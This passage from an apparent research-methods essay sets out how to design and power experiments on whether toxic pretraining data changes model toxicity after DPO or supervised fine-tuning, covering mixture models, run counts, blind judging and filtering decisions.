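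Moving from A to B replaces some web text with toxic data, as in the main series. Moving from C to B also raises the toxic share but keeps the forum share at 20%, which separates the effect of toxicity from that of style.

Let a, b and c be the fractions of A, B and C in a blend, so that a + b + c = 1. The usual model, introduced by the statistician Henry Scheffé, is

m = β₁a + β₂b + β₃c + β₁₂ab + β₁₃ac + β₂₃bc

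For a mixture with fractions a, b and c of datasets A, B and C, a quadratic Scheffé model predicts a harm score: y = β₁a + β₂b + β₃c + β₁₂ab + β₁₃ac + β₂₃bc. The model has no separate constant because the fractions always add up to one. The first three coefficients are the predicted scores for training on each dataset alone. A negative β₁₂ means that a blend of A and B is safer than the weighted average of the two, but not necessarily safer than both A and B alone. Setting c to zero and differentiating shows that the fitted curve has a minimum between A and B only if −β₁₂ is larger than |β₁ − β₂|.

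With three data sources, six mixtures are just enough to estimate the six coefficients of a quadratic model, so the design needs a seventh, such as an equal mix of all three, to check the fit. A quadratic model with q sources has q(q + 1)/2 coefficients, which is 15 for five sources and 55 for ten. With more than four or five sources, it makes sense to combine similar ones first.

### How many runs

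Let s be the standard deviation of the scores between runs at the same dose, and δ the true difference between two doses. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs needed at each dose is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²s²/δ² = 15.7s²/δ²

Toxigen scores rose from their lowest point to the 20% mark by about 2.5 points after DPO and 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning. If s is 1 point, detecting the rise takes 15.7/6.25 = 2.5 runs for DPO, rounded up to 3, and 15.7/0.5625 = 27.9 runs for supervised fine-tuning, rounded up to 28.

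| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per dose for 2.5 points | Runs per dose for 0.75 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 3 | 28 |
| 2 points | 11 | 112 |
| 4 points | 41 | 447 |

Three runs per dose is too few even if s is 1. The formula's cut-off of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the noise is known, but with only six scores to estimate it from, the correct cut-off is 2.78. This lowers the power from 80% to about 64%, and reaching 80% takes four runs per dose. Pooling the noise estimate across many doses would recover most of the lost power, but only if the runs vary equally at every dose. When the formula gives 28 runs, the correction adds only one.

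A standard deviation of 1 point may be optimistic too. It is plausible for tests of general ability, but safety scores can vary much more. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text, with five runs on each version. The standard deviations were about 0.4 points on a combined benchmark, and the versions differed by 1.2 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, a 9-point spread that suggests a standard deviation of about 4. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimated that it would need 11 seeds per arm to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5.

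Tice and colleagues defend their single runs by citing evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. Part of that evidence comes from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was stable, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their gender bias scores also varied widely, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that toxicity would also be stable across seeds.

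Reusing seeds across arms can reduce noise. If run 1 in every arm uses the same initial weights and the same order of shared text, some of the chance variation cancels when the experimenter subtracts one arm from another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports baseline scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, but the gain from its method was almost constant, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

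The pilot's 22 runs will indicate only roughly which row of the table applies, because the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. If the estimate is 2 points, the confirmation stage needs 12 runs in each of the four main arms (clean, toxic, placebo and 40% toxic), allowing for the cut-off problem. The other three arms can have four runs each, which is enough to detect a difference of about 3 points from a main arm. The total is 60 runs, or 82 with the pilot.

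Each Olmo run took at most 192 chip-hours, and most of the runs here would be shorter. Pretraining all 82 would take less than 16,000 chip-hours, compared with the roughly 20,000 that Tice and colleagues used for each of their much larger models. Detecting the 0.75-point upturn after supervised fine-tuning would take over 100 runs per dose at this noise level, so this experiment isn't designed to detect it.

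### From pilot to confirmation

The experimenter fits both monotonic and non-monotonic curves to the pilot data, averages them, and picks the non-zero dose with the lowest predicted toxicity. The experimenter then tests this dose in new runs and leaves the pilot scores out of the final estimate, because the dose was selected partly by luck. The confirmation stage compares only this dose with the clean models, so it needs no correction for the eight doses tried earlier.

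Before the confirmation runs start, the experimenter publishes the candidate dose, the prompts, the judges, the smallest difference that matters (here 2.5 points) and the analysis code. The published plan should also cover failed runs. Two of the 50 models in *PolyPythias* were outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. One such run could create or hide a dip. A sensible rule is to replace any run whose loss spikes past a set limit, before anyone measures its toxicity, and to report results with and without it.

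The judging should be blind, as it was in the CLARITY studies of bisphenol A. Someone outside the analysis gives each model a random code and mixes answers from all the arms before judging. Two automatic judges built in different ways, one of them chosen in advance as the main judge, rate every answer, and people rate a random sample. If the dip is missing from either the other judge's ratings or the human ratings, it may reflect how the main judge scores forum-style writing.

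The evaluation also needs enough prompts to distinguish one mixture from another. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same configuration differed by eight points on a harm score. The study measured refusals with ten prompts, so a refusal rate of 50% had a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. It estimates that distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error in a toxicity score near 27 is under half a point.

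The final report should give the score of every run at every dose, before and after each kind of post-training, including doses dropped in the confirmation stage. Readers can then fit their own curves and see whether the conclusion depends on a single dose.

### What to do with the result

The decision depends on the change from the clean models to the candidate dose and the change from the candidate dose to the 40% dose. "Clearly" means significant at the 5% level.

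| Result | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonic, rising | The interval for the candidate dose rules out a benefit of 2.5 points, and 40% is clearly worse than clean | Filter out toxic text |
| Monotonic, falling or levelling off | The candidate dose is clearly safer than clean, with no clear rise by 40% | Use the lowest dose that gives most of the benefit |
| Flat | The 90% intervals for both differences lie within 2.5 points of zero | Add no toxic text, and filter according to cost and the base model's safety |
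| U-shaped | The candidate dose is clearly safer than both clean and 40% | Test the candidate dose on a larger model |
| Undecided | Anything else | Train more models, or use the default below |

Concluding that a dose-response relationship is flat requires evidence that the difference between doses is small, not just a non-significant difference. With 12 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points, the experiment has about an 80% chance of showing that the effects of two doses differ by less than 2.5 points if their true effects are equal.

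In the second and fourth rows, the placebo can change the decision, because the developer should use non-toxic forum text if it works as well as the toxic text.

If the experiment is inconclusive and there is no money for more runs, the case for filtering starts with the base model, where there is good evidence that toxic text does harm. Anyone who obtains the base model, or undoes its safety training, gets that harm without the possible benefit. Filtering is also easier to reverse than including toxic text, because a developer can add the text late in training but can't remove it from a finished model. Tice and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of relying on filters, think filtering may remain important for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

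The argument against filtering is that it also removes useful text. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents, including a lot of harmless discussion of AI. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering for toxicity made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering questions in most subjects. They argue that developers shouldn't assume that removing bad data improves a model. An inconclusive experiment doesn't support that assumption, and the existing DPO results, where toxicity fell by 12 points or more, are evidence against it.

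Filtering is the better default for a developer who will release the base model or do little post-training. The case for paying for a stricter filter is weak for a developer who controls every use of the model and relies on a method like DPO. But neither developer should add billions of toxic tokens based on an unsettled result.
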